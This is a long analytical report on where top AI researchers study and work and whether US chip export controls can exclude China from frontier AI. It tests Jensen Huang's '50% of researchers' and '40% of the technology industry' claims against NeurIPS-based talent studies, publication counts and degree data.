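# Where the world's top AI researchers are, how much of the world's technology industry China holds, and whether China can be excluded from frontier AI

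## What is claimed about China's researchers and its technology industry?

Since 2022 the United States government has restricted sales of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, citing the military uses of advanced AI. The restrictions also help American AI companies keep their lead. Critics argue that withholding chips will not keep China out of frontier AI because it already has so much of what AI needs, especially researchers. The most prominent critic is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers prefer. He relies largely on two claims, that China has half of the world's AI researchers and that it makes up about 40% of the world's technology industry.

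Huang gave both numbers on 15 April 2026 in a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who published the transcript as *Jensen Huang*. Patel brought up Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic had announced days earlier and was withholding from the public because it was so good at finding security holes in software. He asked whether it would threaten the United States if Chinese laboratories had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies. Huang replied that the computing power for it already exists in China. "They have 50% of the world's AI researchers," he said, and they make 60% of the world's mainstream chips, "maybe more". (Mainstream chips are made with older processes, for cars, appliances and industrial machines.) Later, arguing that Nvidia should be free to compete in China, he said that the country "is about 40% of the world's technology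 industry". He gave no source for any of the three figures.

### What frontier AI needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them. Researchers design a model and the method for training it. Training is a very large calculation in which computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output fits a huge body of text, images and other data. This takes computing power (usually called compute), a great deal of electricity, and the money to pay for it all. Each answer from a finished model also uses compute, in a stage engineers call inference, so a laboratory with more compute can also run more copies of the model.

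Huang divides the subject differently, into what he calls a five-layer cake. He described it in December 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). From bottom to top, the layers are energy, chips, infrastructure (in which he includes buildings, software and capital), models and applications. He places researchers in the top two layers. By his estimate, China has twice as much energy as the United States and builds much faster. He puts the United States "generations ahead" on chips and about six months ahead on frontier models, and China well ahead on open models.

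An AI chip is a processor for this kind of work. Nvidia's are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to produce three-dimensional graphics for video games, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026). Data centres buy something much larger than a single chip, which Huang described at CSIS as a two-ton machine with 1.5 million parts and a price of $3 million. Manufacturers label each generation of chip-making with a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number roughly means more transistors in the same space. Patel said China was at 7nm, because export controls keep it from buying the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed for smaller sizes, while Nvidia was moving to 3nm and below.

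Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods to a country or require a licence for it. The American rules on AI chips have changed several times. Nvidia first designed weaker chips that fell within the limits. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for some of these, which contributed to a $5.5 billion charge on Nvidia's inventory (Stuart Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips to China*). That August it granted licences in return for 15% of the revenue. Around the start of 2026 it approved sales of the H200, a powerful chip though not Nvidia's best. For a long time, the rules also restricted where chips were sent but not who used them, so a customer in Shenzhen could lawfully use Nvidia chips in Malaysia remotely. The Standard reports that the US government has since moved to close that gap.

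An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone with enough compute can download, run and adapt it. Huang usually calls these models "open source", and he told Patel that China contributes more open models than any other country.

### Huang's argument, step by step

What follows is a reconstruction. Huang made these points to Patel in a different order, often in reply to an objection.

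1. China has half of the world's AI researchers, abundant energy and one of the largest chip industries anywhere.
2. Most progress in AI comes from better algorithms, and it is researchers who produce those.
3. Where Chinese chips are weaker, China can connect more of them. Energy there is plentiful, and 7nm chips are about as good as Nvidia's older Hopper generation, on which (Huang says) developers trained most of today's models.
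4. China therefore already has enough compute for the capabilities that worry Americans, and withholding American chips will not prevent them.
5. Withholding chips has a price. The United States gives up its place in a country with about 40% of the world's technology industry, and Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, which makes telecommunications equipment and AI chips, take that place.
6. Chinese developers will then tune their open models to Chinese chips. As the models spread to other countries the chips will spread with them, and American suppliers will lose ground there too.
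7. The United States can stay ahead anyway, by making sure that its own laboratories get the best chips first and in the greatest numbers.

The conclusion is that cutting China off from American AI chips is futile and costly, that the United States should compete in the Chinese market, and that American researchers should talk with Chinese researchers about uses of AI that both sides will rule out.

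The researcher figure supports the claim that the controls are futile, and the 40% figure supports the claim that they are costly. Either claim could be wrong without undermining the other. For example, someone might accept that the controls cost American companies a great deal and still think they work.

Patel asked how Nvidia could win in China because its chips are better if China would do the same things without them. Huang answered that people without a better choice take the only one they have. Patel also disputed Huang's inference from the researcher figure that good researchers make up for missing chips. He said that compute makes researchers productive, so extra chips would help most in a country full of excellent researchers who are short of compute.

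Huang accepts some limits on sales to China. The Next Web quotes him as wanting American companies to have "the best and the most and first", while Chinese buyers are still offered competitive products. In his statement to two House committees on 1 December 2026, as extracted in Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*, he went a little further and accepted that national security must set the boundaries and that some sales should not go ahead. He also warned that restrictions give Huawei a protected home market, and compared this with the loss of 5G mobile networks to Chinese suppliers. Two days later he gave the Senate a shorter written version, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), which includes neither the 50% nor the 40% figure.

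### Who gains

Nvidia gains financially from chip sales to China, according to the Associated Press report *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (ABC News, 2026). The report also cites Huang's complaint to investors in 2025 that a $50 billion Chinese AI market was effectively closed to American industry. Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero, as Jason Ma reported in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China to 0%* (2025).

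Huang's credibility as a witness on China has also suffered. Congress is investigating how restricted Nvidia chips reached China, the part a Singapore-based customer, Megaspeed, may have played, and Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials link to a Chinese spy agency. At the Senate hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of raising profits at the expense of national security (Justin Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The allegations remain unproven, and Huang says he did not believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips or that the executive was a Chinese agent.

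Huang's motive is a reason to check the numbers, which anyone can do without trusting him. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, also argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the controls push Chinese companies towards local suppliers and so build up the rival that Washington fears. He adds that some of the pressure for controls comes from frontier AI laboratories that want protection from competition. Anthropic is one frontier laboratory that supports controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

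### Half of whom?

Huang has used the researcher figure for at least a year, but his wording keeps changing. In Taipei in May 2025 he said that China "has" 50% of the world's AI researchers, as Dyos reported. When Washington moved to block a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, he said that half of them "are Chinese" and that nobody was going to stop them from advancing AI, according to Dao Insights' *50% AI researchers are Chinese*. On a visit to Beijing he said that China was the "home" of 50%, according to Sarawak Tribune's *China home to 50% of world's AI researchers*. In October 2025 Ma reported him saying that about half are in China, and later that month, at an Nvidia conference in Washington, he said that half "come from" China, according to Semafor. He gave three more versions in the conversation with Patel: China has 50% of the researchers, 50% of AI *developers* are in China, and most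 researchers in "all of these AI labs" are Chinese.

These sound like one fact, but they count different people.

| Wording | Who counts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Half of AI researchers are Chinese | Chinese citizens, or perhaps people of Chinese descent, wherever they live | Citizenship or birthplace |
| Half come from China | People who grew up or studied there, wherever they work now | Where each person took a first degree |
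| Half are in China | People who work there now, whatever their origin | Each person's present employer and its location |
| Half of AI developers are in China | Programmers who build things with AI tools, many of whom do no research | Users of programming platforms, by country |

"China has half" could mean either the second or the third.

A made-up example shows how much the versions can differ. Suppose that 50 of 100 researchers studied in China, that 20 of those 50 now work abroad, and that 3 people who studied elsewhere have moved to China. Half of the 100 come from China, but only 33 are there now. The real gap depends on migration and is unlikely to be trivial. The Economist analyzed authors with papers at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a large and selective yearly machine-learning conference. About 35% of those at American institutions had a first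 degree from China, according to the analysis, which appeared in Spanish as La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*. Studies often use NeurIPS authors as a stand-in for top researchers, and a different stand-in could give a different share.

The wording also affects what the claim implies for American policy. If half of the world's AI researchers work in China, American chip policy is aimed at a country that already has those researchers. If they only come from China, some of them work for American companies, and the figure is a reason to keep them there. Huang used it that way in Washington, where, Semafor reports, he went on to say that the United States must remain a country where immigrants want to study and stay. At CSIS, however, he said that half of AI researchers "are Chinese" while listing the strengths of the AI ecosystem *in* China, which would not obviously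 include researchers in California.

The 40% is similarly imprecise. A country's share of an industry might mean the goods its factories produce, the sales of its companies, or its value added, which is the value of its output minus the inputs bought from others. If workers in China assemble a phone around foreign chips, its whole price counts towards China's output, but only part of it counts towards China's value added. The share might also mean demand, or what buyers in China purchase. Huang seems to have had demand at least partly in mind, because his next words to Patel were about conceding "that market", and at CSIS he called China the second-largest technology market in the world. The 60% is narrower and easier to define, but it concerns mainstream chips. Huang makes the further claim that a country strong in those can also make AI chips in quantity, which Patel doubts.

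### What exclusion can mean

Policies to exclude China from frontier AI differ in what they deny it.

Most of the argument concerns chips. A government can withhold finished chips, the machines that make them, or the use of chips in other countries' data centres. Amodei's position covers the first two, and the newest American restrictions extend to the third.

A government can restrict the movement of people and knowledge by refusing visas, closing university places to foreigners or discouraging joint research. Semafor reports that the number of Chinese students at American universities has fallen by more than a quarter from its peak in 2019–20, though rival offers from other countries may explain part of the fall. The "come from" version of the researcher claim is the most relevant to these restrictions, because the people they turn away might otherwise have worked in American laboratories.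 Huang told Patel that dialogue between the two countries' researchers is already "glaringly missing".

The United States can stop its companies from selling to China, or refuse to buy Chinese AI products and press its allies to do the same. China can also block American products. Ma writes that Chinese regulators have reportedly told domestic companies not to buy the Nvidia chips designed to meet American limits, and Huang joked at CSIS that Nvidia must be the first company in history that both sides have banned. China's own policy may therefore account for some of its separation from American chips.

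Finally, a country can be left out of the bodies that set standards and agree on limits. Two blocs may be forming. Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia, Huang fit into US-China AI race* reports that the United States launched an alliance called Pax Silica in December 2025, and that Beijing countered it in 2026 with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Pax Silica is an imperfect example because, according to the article, its purpose is access to rare earth minerals. Huang proposes an understanding about what not to use AI for, which would require China's participation.

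All four kinds of exclusion can aim to stop a country or to delay it, and people on both sides switch between these aims. Huang's remark about the H20 was about stopping China. Patel immediately conceded that China could eventually train a model like Mythos, but he argued for delaying it. Citing estimates that China can produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States, he said that American laboratories would reach dangerous capabilities first and could hold a model back while companies repaired their software. He also cared about scale, because a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Huang replied that China had already passed the threshold, and that if the next few years are critical, the world's AI models must run on American technology during those years. When Patel asked how that would prevent an attack, Huang said there was no guarantee either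 way.

Officials who favour controls also speak both of stopping China and of delaying it. Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the December hearing, wanted to cut off China's access to advanced chips completely and keep it cut off. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, discussing controls on chip-making equipment, spoke of an American lead that "has to be sustained", according to ABC News, which is a claim about timing. If China reaches a given capability at some point, that is enough to show that controls cannot stop it, but showing that they do not even delay it requires an argument that China would have got there no sooner with the chips.

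## Where do top AI researchers train, and where do they work?

*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in September 2026, found that 57% of top-tier AI researchers have an undergraduate degree from China and 41% work there. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, the endowment's Singapore-based centre, counted researchers with papers at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. They used much the same method as the earlier studies of NeurIPS 2019 and NeurIPS 2022 by MacroPolo, a think tank run by the Paulson Institute in Chicago. MacroPolo closed in 2025.

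Huang's "half" is too low for the share of top researchers who come from China and too high for the share who work there. He was already saying 50% in May 2025, before the newest edition came out. The latest results then were for 2022, when 47% of top-tier researchers came from China and 28% worked there. If he had this series in mind, he took the figure for where researchers come from and often presented it as a figure for where they are.

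### How the studies count

In these studies, a top-tier researcher is an author of a paper that NeurIPS accepted. The conference accepted 21.6% of submissions in 2019 and about a quarter in 2022, and it is strong in neural networks and deep learning, which lie behind much of the recent progress in AI. MacroPolo calls these authors roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, apparently because about that share of submissions gets in. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* explains that it did not use citations instead because survey papers attract them easily and groups of authors can inflate one another's totals. It adds that studies of citations tend to give China a much larger share.

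Looking up careers by hand is slow, so MacroPolo took a random sample of papers and traced the careers of everyone who wrote them. The sample included 175 papers with 675 authors for 2019, and 186 papers with 867 authors for 2022. The margin of error is 7 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a reported share of 47% is compatible with a true share of about 40% to 54%. Estimates for smaller groups, such as Indian graduates, are even less certain.

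The researchers searched LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources for each author's undergraduate and graduate universities, current employer, country of work and the country of the employer's headquarters. They treated the country of the undergraduate degree as the author's country of origin. If an author listed several employers, they used the email address on the paper to decide which one to count.

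凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) describes the career of the computer scientist Kaiming He, who studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. There he and his colleagues wrote the paper on residual networks that, by *Nature*'s tally, is the most cited of this century. MacroPolo's rules would have counted him then as a Chinese-origin researcher working in China for an American organisation. He is now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Google DeepMind, so they would count him as working in the United States. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent computer scientist, grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, so the same rules would count her as American in origin. Researchers who grew up in China and took their first degree abroad are probably more common than those who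 did the reverse, so the studies may slightly understate how many grew up in China.

At least in the 2019 results, "working" in a country includes studying there for a doctorate. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) estimates that sending home all international students would remove more than 60% of the top-tier AI students in the United States and nearly 20% of the country's whole pool of researchers, which implies that students made up a little under a third of that pool. Some of them had presumably not yet decided where to make a career.

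Damien Ma and Yang could trace far more people because they started from existing records. NeurIPS takes submissions through OpenReview, a website where researchers fill in their own career histories. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ma and Yang processed these histories with AI tools and had people check the results. Of the 25,677 researchers who wrote 5,823 papers, they could follow 10,280 (40%) from first degree to present employer.

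Those 10,280 authors are not a random sample, because only authors who keep a full profile are included. A random sample of that size would have a sampling error of less than one percentage point. The sample also has too many academics and too few people from industry, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. Damien Ma and Yang say this imbalance affects the direction of the results for Europe, but not for the United States or China. They recorded workplaces in the year after each conference, so the 2025 edition describes where people worked in 2026.

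### From 2019 to 2025

| | 2019 | 2022, original count | 2022, recount | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors traced | 675 | 867 | 3,153 | 10,280 |
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 46% | 57% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% | 20% | 13% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | nearly 60% | 42% | 46% | 34% |

MacroPolo produced the 2019 results and the original count for 2022, and Carnegie China produced the rest. The Chinese first-degree shares for the 2019 and 2022 conferences appear in MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). The American shares come from press accounts, VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* for 2019 and The New York Times' *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S* for 2022.

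The table has two columns for 2022 because sources give two sets of workplace shares. MacroPolo's edition put 42% of researchers in the United States and 28% in China, and MIT Technology Review (2024) reported the Chinese figure at the time. The Carnegie Endowment instead compares its 2025 results with 46% and 27%, probably because of a larger sample. Hindustan Times reports that Damien Ma and Yang tracked 3,153 of 2022's 9,617 authors, more than three times as many as MacroPolo, so they seem to have counted that year again. The differences, four points for the United States and one for China, are well within MacroPolo's margin of error.

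The United States' share fell by 12 points between 2022 and 2025 when measured from the 2022 recount, and by 8 points when measured from the original 2022 count. The choice makes little difference for China. The recount is the better baseline because the same people produced both it and the 2025 figures.

Comparisons with 2019 need more care because MacroPolo's figures for that year seem to count researchers by their employer's nationality. If so, a researcher at Microsoft in Beijing would have counted toward the American share. MacroPolo reported that American institutions employed nearly 60% of top-tier researchers and Chinese institutions 10.6%. The method seems to have had little effect on China's share. Chinese-origin researchers made up 29% of the total, and MacroPolo found that 34% of them were physically in China. That is about 10% of all researchers, close to the share at Chinese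 institutions.

The change since then is too large for differences in method to explain. In 2020 MacroPolo calculated that if the United States sent home every researcher of Chinese origin, it would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers, China's number would more than double, and the American lead would shrink by two-thirds. Applying those changes to the 2019 shares gives about 42% of top-tier researchers in the United States and 28% in China. MacroPolo later found those same shares for 2022, although no such expulsion had taken place. China's share rose mainly because so many new Chinese-origin authors joined the conference.

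If the authors whom Damien Ma and Yang traced are typical, the number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 4,500 to 8,800, even though the US share fell. The number in China quadrupled, from about 2,600 to 10,400. Much of this growth came from the expansion of the conference, which accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022 while still rejecting about three in four. Being a NeurIPS author may be a little less exclusive than it was.

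MacroPolo also traced all 955 researchers who wrote the papers that the 2022 organisers picked for oral presentation, a group it regards as roughly the top 2% of researchers. The United States was still by far the most common place for them to work. China was already weaker at the very top in an earlier study of NeurIPS 2018, in which MacroPolo (2019) credited Chinese-born researchers with about 9% of the most elite research but about 25% of the upper tier. So China's lead among all NeurIPS authors may not extend to the people most likely to make a breakthrough.

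China's six-point lead as a workplace in the 2025 sample could result from fairly ordinary differences in who fills in a profile. If 42% of the authors working in China kept full profiles, against 35% of those in the United States, the true numbers in the two countries would be about equal. Such a difference could not explain the swing since 2022, when the United States led by 19 points, unless people's habits had also changed a great deal in three years. The Economist's separate sample, which put Chinese-origin authors at 51% of the 2025 conference, is another reason not to rely on the last few points. It seems safe to say that China has caught up with the United States as a workplace for this group, and likely that it has moved ahead.

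### Ahead as a workplace, behind in migration

The Carnegie Endowment reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. This sounds like one year's arrivals minus one year's departures. In fact each figure is the number of researchers in the sample who work in a country minus the number who took their first degree there, however long ago they moved. The numbers of graduates in Hindustan Times make this easy to check:

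- **China:** 5,903 graduates − 1,729 = 4,174 people working there, or 40.6% of 10,280.
- **United States:** 1,369 graduates + 2,145 = 3,514 people working there, or 34.2%.

Both percentages match those in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* to the decimal.

The retention rates give a rough split of each net figure into people who left and people who came. China's rate is 69%, so about 4,070 of its 5,903 graduates work in China and about 1,830 work elsewhere. Only about 100 people with a first degree from another country work in China. The American rate is 89%, so about 1,220 of the 1,369 graduates work in the United States and about 150 work abroad. About 2,300 people with a first degree from another country work in the United States.

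More top AI researchers work in China than in the United States, even though nearly a third of those who studied in China leave. This is because China produces more than four times as many of these researchers as the United States does. Of those working in China, 97% also studied there as undergraduates, while about two-thirds of those working in the United States took their first degree abroad.

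The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that over the past two years China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered lucrative research grants to attract more foreigners. These policies may be too recent to have much effect on a count of this kind. For now, China's strength in researchers depends almost entirely on its own universities.

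### More graduates, and more of them in China

For a country that attracts few people from abroad, the share of the world's researchers who work there is roughly its share of graduates multiplied by its retention rate. In China's case this works well. For 2022 it gives 46% × 57% = 26.2%, and for 2025 it gives 57% × 69% = 39.3%, each about one point below the true share. The missing point is mostly the few people who come from elsewhere. (For the United States the formula is useless. It gives about 12%, when the real share is 34%.)

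Changing one factor at a time shows how much each contributed to China's rise.

| Chinese share of graduates | Retention rate | Implied share working in China |
|---|---|---|
| 46% (2022) | 57% (2022) | 26.2% |
| 57% (2025) | 57% (2022) | 32.5% |
| 46% (2022) | 69% (2025) | 31.7% |
| 57% (2025) | 69% (2025) | 39.3% |

More graduates alone would have added 6.3 points, and better retention alone 5.5. The remaining 1.3 points arise because the higher retention rate also applies to the additional graduates. The two changes therefore mattered about equally, as they did from 2019 to 2022 if MacroPolo's figures can be combined with the recount. In those years, China's share of graduates rose from 29% to 46%, and its retention rate from 34% to 57%. More graduates alone would have added about 6 points, and better retention alone about 7.

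This matters for anyone who hopes to limit the number of top researchers in China, because American employers and visa officers have some influence over how many Chinese graduates stay at home but very little over how many China educates. If retention had remained at its 2022 level, about 700 more of the Chinese-origin researchers in the 2025 sample would be working outside China. China's share would be about 34%, the same as the American share is now, and the United States would lead by however many of the 700 had gone there. The rise in retention therefore accounts for China's lead, but China's share would have grown by several points without it.

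Retention was low in 2019 mainly because Chinese graduates went to the United States for a doctorate and stayed. MacroPolo found that 56% of Chinese-origin researchers were in the United States that year. Among those who had finished graduate school there, 88% had stayed to work and 10% had returned to China. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) looks at what became of such researchers later. The retention rate counts both people who never left China and people who returned, such as Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and then co-founded the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI.

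Damien Ma attributes the rise in retention to conditions in both China and the United States. China now has a "formidable" AI industry, he says in The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), and companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI need researchers. Pay in China has come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels, he says in InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). American visa rules have also made it harder for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering to enter the United States.

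The studies do not show how much each cause contributed. The presidential order on visas that the Carnegie Endowment cites dates from May 2020, so it was already in force when MacroPolo did its 2022 count. That might suggest that jobs and pay had more effect than visa restrictions after 2022. But a doctorate takes about five years, so a student whom the United States turned away in 2020 could well have been finishing one in China by 2025.

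Researchers from other countries may have become less mobile too. MacroPolo found that 42% of all top-tier researchers worked abroad in 2022, down 13 points from 2019.

### Between China and the United States

Researchers still move mostly from China to the United States. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment counted 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022.

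"US-origin" here means that a person's first degree is American. A Chinese citizen who went to college in California and then returned home would count as a US-origin researcher in China. So even fewer Americans may have moved to China than the ratio indicates.

The ratio also depends on very few US-origin researchers in China. About 1,830 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2025 sample worked outside China. Even if all of them were in the United States, a ratio of 30 to 1 would mean only about 60 US-origin researchers in China. The same calculation for 2022 gives no more than 14. With so few, five more or fewer would have changed the 2022 ratio considerably, so the fall from 46 to 30 may partly be chance.

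There are also many more Chinese-origin than US-origin researchers, which pushes the ratio up. After adjustment for this, a Chinese-origin researcher in 2022 was about 20 times as likely to be in the United States as a US-origin researcher was to be in China. By 2025 this had fallen to about 7 times. By this measure the imbalance has shrunk faster than in the published ratios, though the same small numbers make this uncertain.

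American institutions have come to depend more on Chinese graduates. Among researchers working in the United States, the share with a first degree from China rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that the share was 38% in MacroPolo's 2022 edition, which would put it slightly above 40% in 2025 if the two editions are comparable. The Economist's estimate is lower, at about 35%.

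This share rose even though more Chinese graduates stay at home, because there are so many more of them. Chinese-origin researchers outside China fell only slightly as a share of the whole sample, from about 20% in the 2022 recount to about 18% in 2025. The share of all researchers working in the United States fell much further, from 46% to 34%, so Chinese graduates became a larger part of the American group. This is a problem for a policy of excluding China by restricting visas, because the people affected belong to one of the largest groups of researchers at American institutions.

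### Everyone else

Three-quarters of the researchers in the 2025 sample work in China or the United States. The rest are spread across many countries, few of which have much prospect of competing with either.

Europe had 10.2% of top-tier researchers in 2019, almost as many as China. The Carnegie Endowment finds Europe slightly more attractive as a workplace in 2025 than in 2022 but weaker on the other measures. Europe keeps 60% of its graduates, and China, which used to keep a smaller share, now keeps a larger one. ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford have dropped out of the list of top institutions. The shortage of industry researchers in the sample is more likely to have affected these results than any others.

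India educates many more top researchers than it employs. Its share of graduates was 6.2% in 2022 and 4% in 2025, although the Hindustan Times notes that the absolute number has not necessarily fallen. Only 10% of the 411 Indian graduates in the 2025 sample work in India, the lowest retention rate of the 11 countries and regions in the data. MacroPolo had concluded that India was getting better at keeping its researchers, because about a fifth stayed in 2022 and almost none had in 2019. But a fifth of the Indians in a sample of 867 people is probably only about ten, too few to establish a trend.

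South Korea has done much better, with a retention rate of 77%, second only to the United States. Its technical university KAIST rose 12 places to third on the list of institutions, behind Peking University and Tsinghua. Singapore now has two universities in the top 20. The National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th.

Google was first on that list in 2022. It may have fallen because it publishes less of its research, even if it employs as many good researchers as before. Universities have more reason to keep publishing, and the number of Chinese universities in the top ten rose from two to five.

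## Do other ways of counting give the same answer?

Other counts also show more AI researchers now working in China than in the United States, but the size of the lead varies widely. The ratio is about 1.2 to one among NeurIPS authors and more than three to one among everyone who publishes on AI. All of these counts miss many of the people who build frontier models, because their employers publish little of that work.

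### The same conference, counted again

The closest check on the Carnegie Endowment's study is The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent*, because it covers the same conference. The magazine looked at 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with about 4,000 authors. According to VnEconomy, it found that 51% of the authors had started out in China and 12% in the United States, compared with 57% and 13% in the Carnegie study. It also found that 37% worked in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, compared with Carnegie's 41%.

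The two analyses differ mainly in how many authors come from China. In both, nearly 70% of Chinese graduates stay in China, so the smaller share of Chinese graduates in The Economist's sample is enough to explain its smaller share of people working in China.

The counts also agree on how much American institutions depend on Chinese graduates. Segye Ilbo's *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상* reports that 21.2% of the 5,903 Chinese graduates in the Carnegie sample work in the United States. That is about 1,250 people, or 36% of all the researchers working there, close to The Economist's figure of about 35%. The same calculation for 2022 gives 32%. The four-point rise since then therefore started from 32%, not MacroPolo's 38%, so the estimate of slightly above 40%, which adds the rise to MacroPolo's figure, is too high.

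Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between 51% and 57%. If a share *p* comes from a random sample of *n* people, its margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is 1.5 percentage points for The Economist's sample and 1.0 for the Carnegie Endowment's. The margin for the difference between the two shares is √(1.5² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.8 points, well below the actual difference of about 6.

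That formula treats authors as independent, but co-authors often studied in the same country. In the worst case, co-authors would always share an origin, and The Economist would in effect have 600 observations instead of 4,000, with a margin of error of 4.0 points. If the Carnegie sample also shrank to one observation for each of the conference's 5,823 papers, the margin for the difference would be 4.2 points, still well below 6.

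Missing profiles are a more likely explanation, because the Carnegie sample leaves out authors without a complete history. If The Economist's 51% is correct for all authors, complete histories for 45% of Chinese-origin authors and 35% of everyone else would produce the Carnegie result. A difference of that size would not be surprising, because students and academics have more reason than company engineers to keep their profiles up to date, and Chinese AI researchers are more often students.

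The results for 2022 are some evidence against this, since the profile method and MacroPolo's random sample of papers gave China almost the same share of graduates. But MacroPolo's margin of error was too wide to rule out a 6-point bias.

The Economist's sample may also have gaps. If its journalists looked authors up online, as MacroPolo did, they probably had the most trouble finding young researchers in China who have no web page in English, which would make 51% too low. It is hard to say which figure is closer to the truth, but fewer than half of these authors work in China in both analyses.

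Counting by the institution printed on each paper avoids the problem of missing profiles but doesn't show where anyone studied. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) counted every accepted paper at NeurIPS 2025 this way. They found that Chinese and American institutions account for much of the authorship, and named Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main centres.

The Economist also projects that twice as many AI experts could be working in China as in the United States by 2028 if present trends continue, VnEconomy reports. The Carnegie results show a similar trend, with the number of researchers in China for each one in the United States rising from about 0.6 in 2022 to 1.2 in 2025. Another doubling would take it to 2.4. Two to one by 2028 is possible, but only if the trends don't slow. Continued in a straight line, they would take China's share of graduates to about 68% and its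 retention rate to about 81%, which is higher than South Korea's rate today. Retention gets harder to raise as it rises, because the people still leaving are probably those with the strongest reasons to go.

### Everyone who publishes

NeurIPS accepts only a small part of the world's AI research. Dimensions, Digital Science's large database of publications, grants and patents, covers much more of it. Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, summarises a study of the years 2000 to 2024 by the company's chief executive, Daniel Hook. The world produced about 60,000 AI publications in 2024, roughly ten times the number of papers at NeurIPS 2025. China's output that year matched that of the United States, Britain and the European Union combined, and its work received more than 40% of the world's citation attention. The research is spread widely within China, where 156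 institutions each published more than 50 AI papers.

Hook put the number of active AI researchers in China at 30,000. 凤凰网 reports a more recent Digital Science figure of 51,000, compared with 14,000 in the United States. China is unlikely to have gained 21,000 researchers in little more than a year, so the company may have changed whom it counts. The larger figure may include students. Digital Science says that 47% of China's researchers are still students, and removing them from the 51,000 leaves about 27,000, fairly close to the earlier number.

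This count gives the most support to Huang's claim that China *has* half of the world's AI researchers. If there are 51,000 in China and 14,000 in the United States, China has at least half unless more than 37,000 work in the rest of the world. The Economist, apparently using the same data, says that China has more active researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, so Britain and Europe have fewer than 37,000 between them. Adding researchers in India, Japan, South Korea, Canada and other countries could bring China's share below 50%, though probably not far below.

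A count this broad gives someone who wrote a minor paper on crop images the same weight as the inventor of a widely used training method. It also favours countries where students need publications to graduate or academics need them for promotion. Only about 30% of Western researchers are students. If that rate holds for the United States, leaving students out reduces China's lead from 3.6 to one to about 2.8 to one. But a large number of students is a long-term advantage, since many will be experienced researchers in ten years.

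Degrees are a still broader measure. In 2020 China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering and the United States about 500,000, according to 凤凰网. For its *AI Talent Report* of January 2025, the White House Council of Economic Advisers tried to count only the degrees that matter for AI. It judged 154 of the 2,320 fields of study in American records to be relevant. It had to define relevance broadly because American universities awarded only 205 doctorates in artificial intelligence itself in 2022, compared with 1,484 in computer science. The comparison with China is rough because China publishes figures only for broad categories such as "science", but it shows China awarding more relevant bachelor's degrees and doctorates than the United States, with faster growth in both.

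Degree counts measure the supply of people who could work in AI, and most of those people do something else. They also credit a country with foreigners who may leave. Non-citizens received 59% of AI-related doctorates from American universities in 2022. The Council of Economic Advisers says that the United States still produces a larger share of top AI researchers than other countries. This contradicts the NeurIPS studies if "produces" refers to first degrees, but it could be true of doctorates, because so many Chinese graduates earned their doctorates in America.

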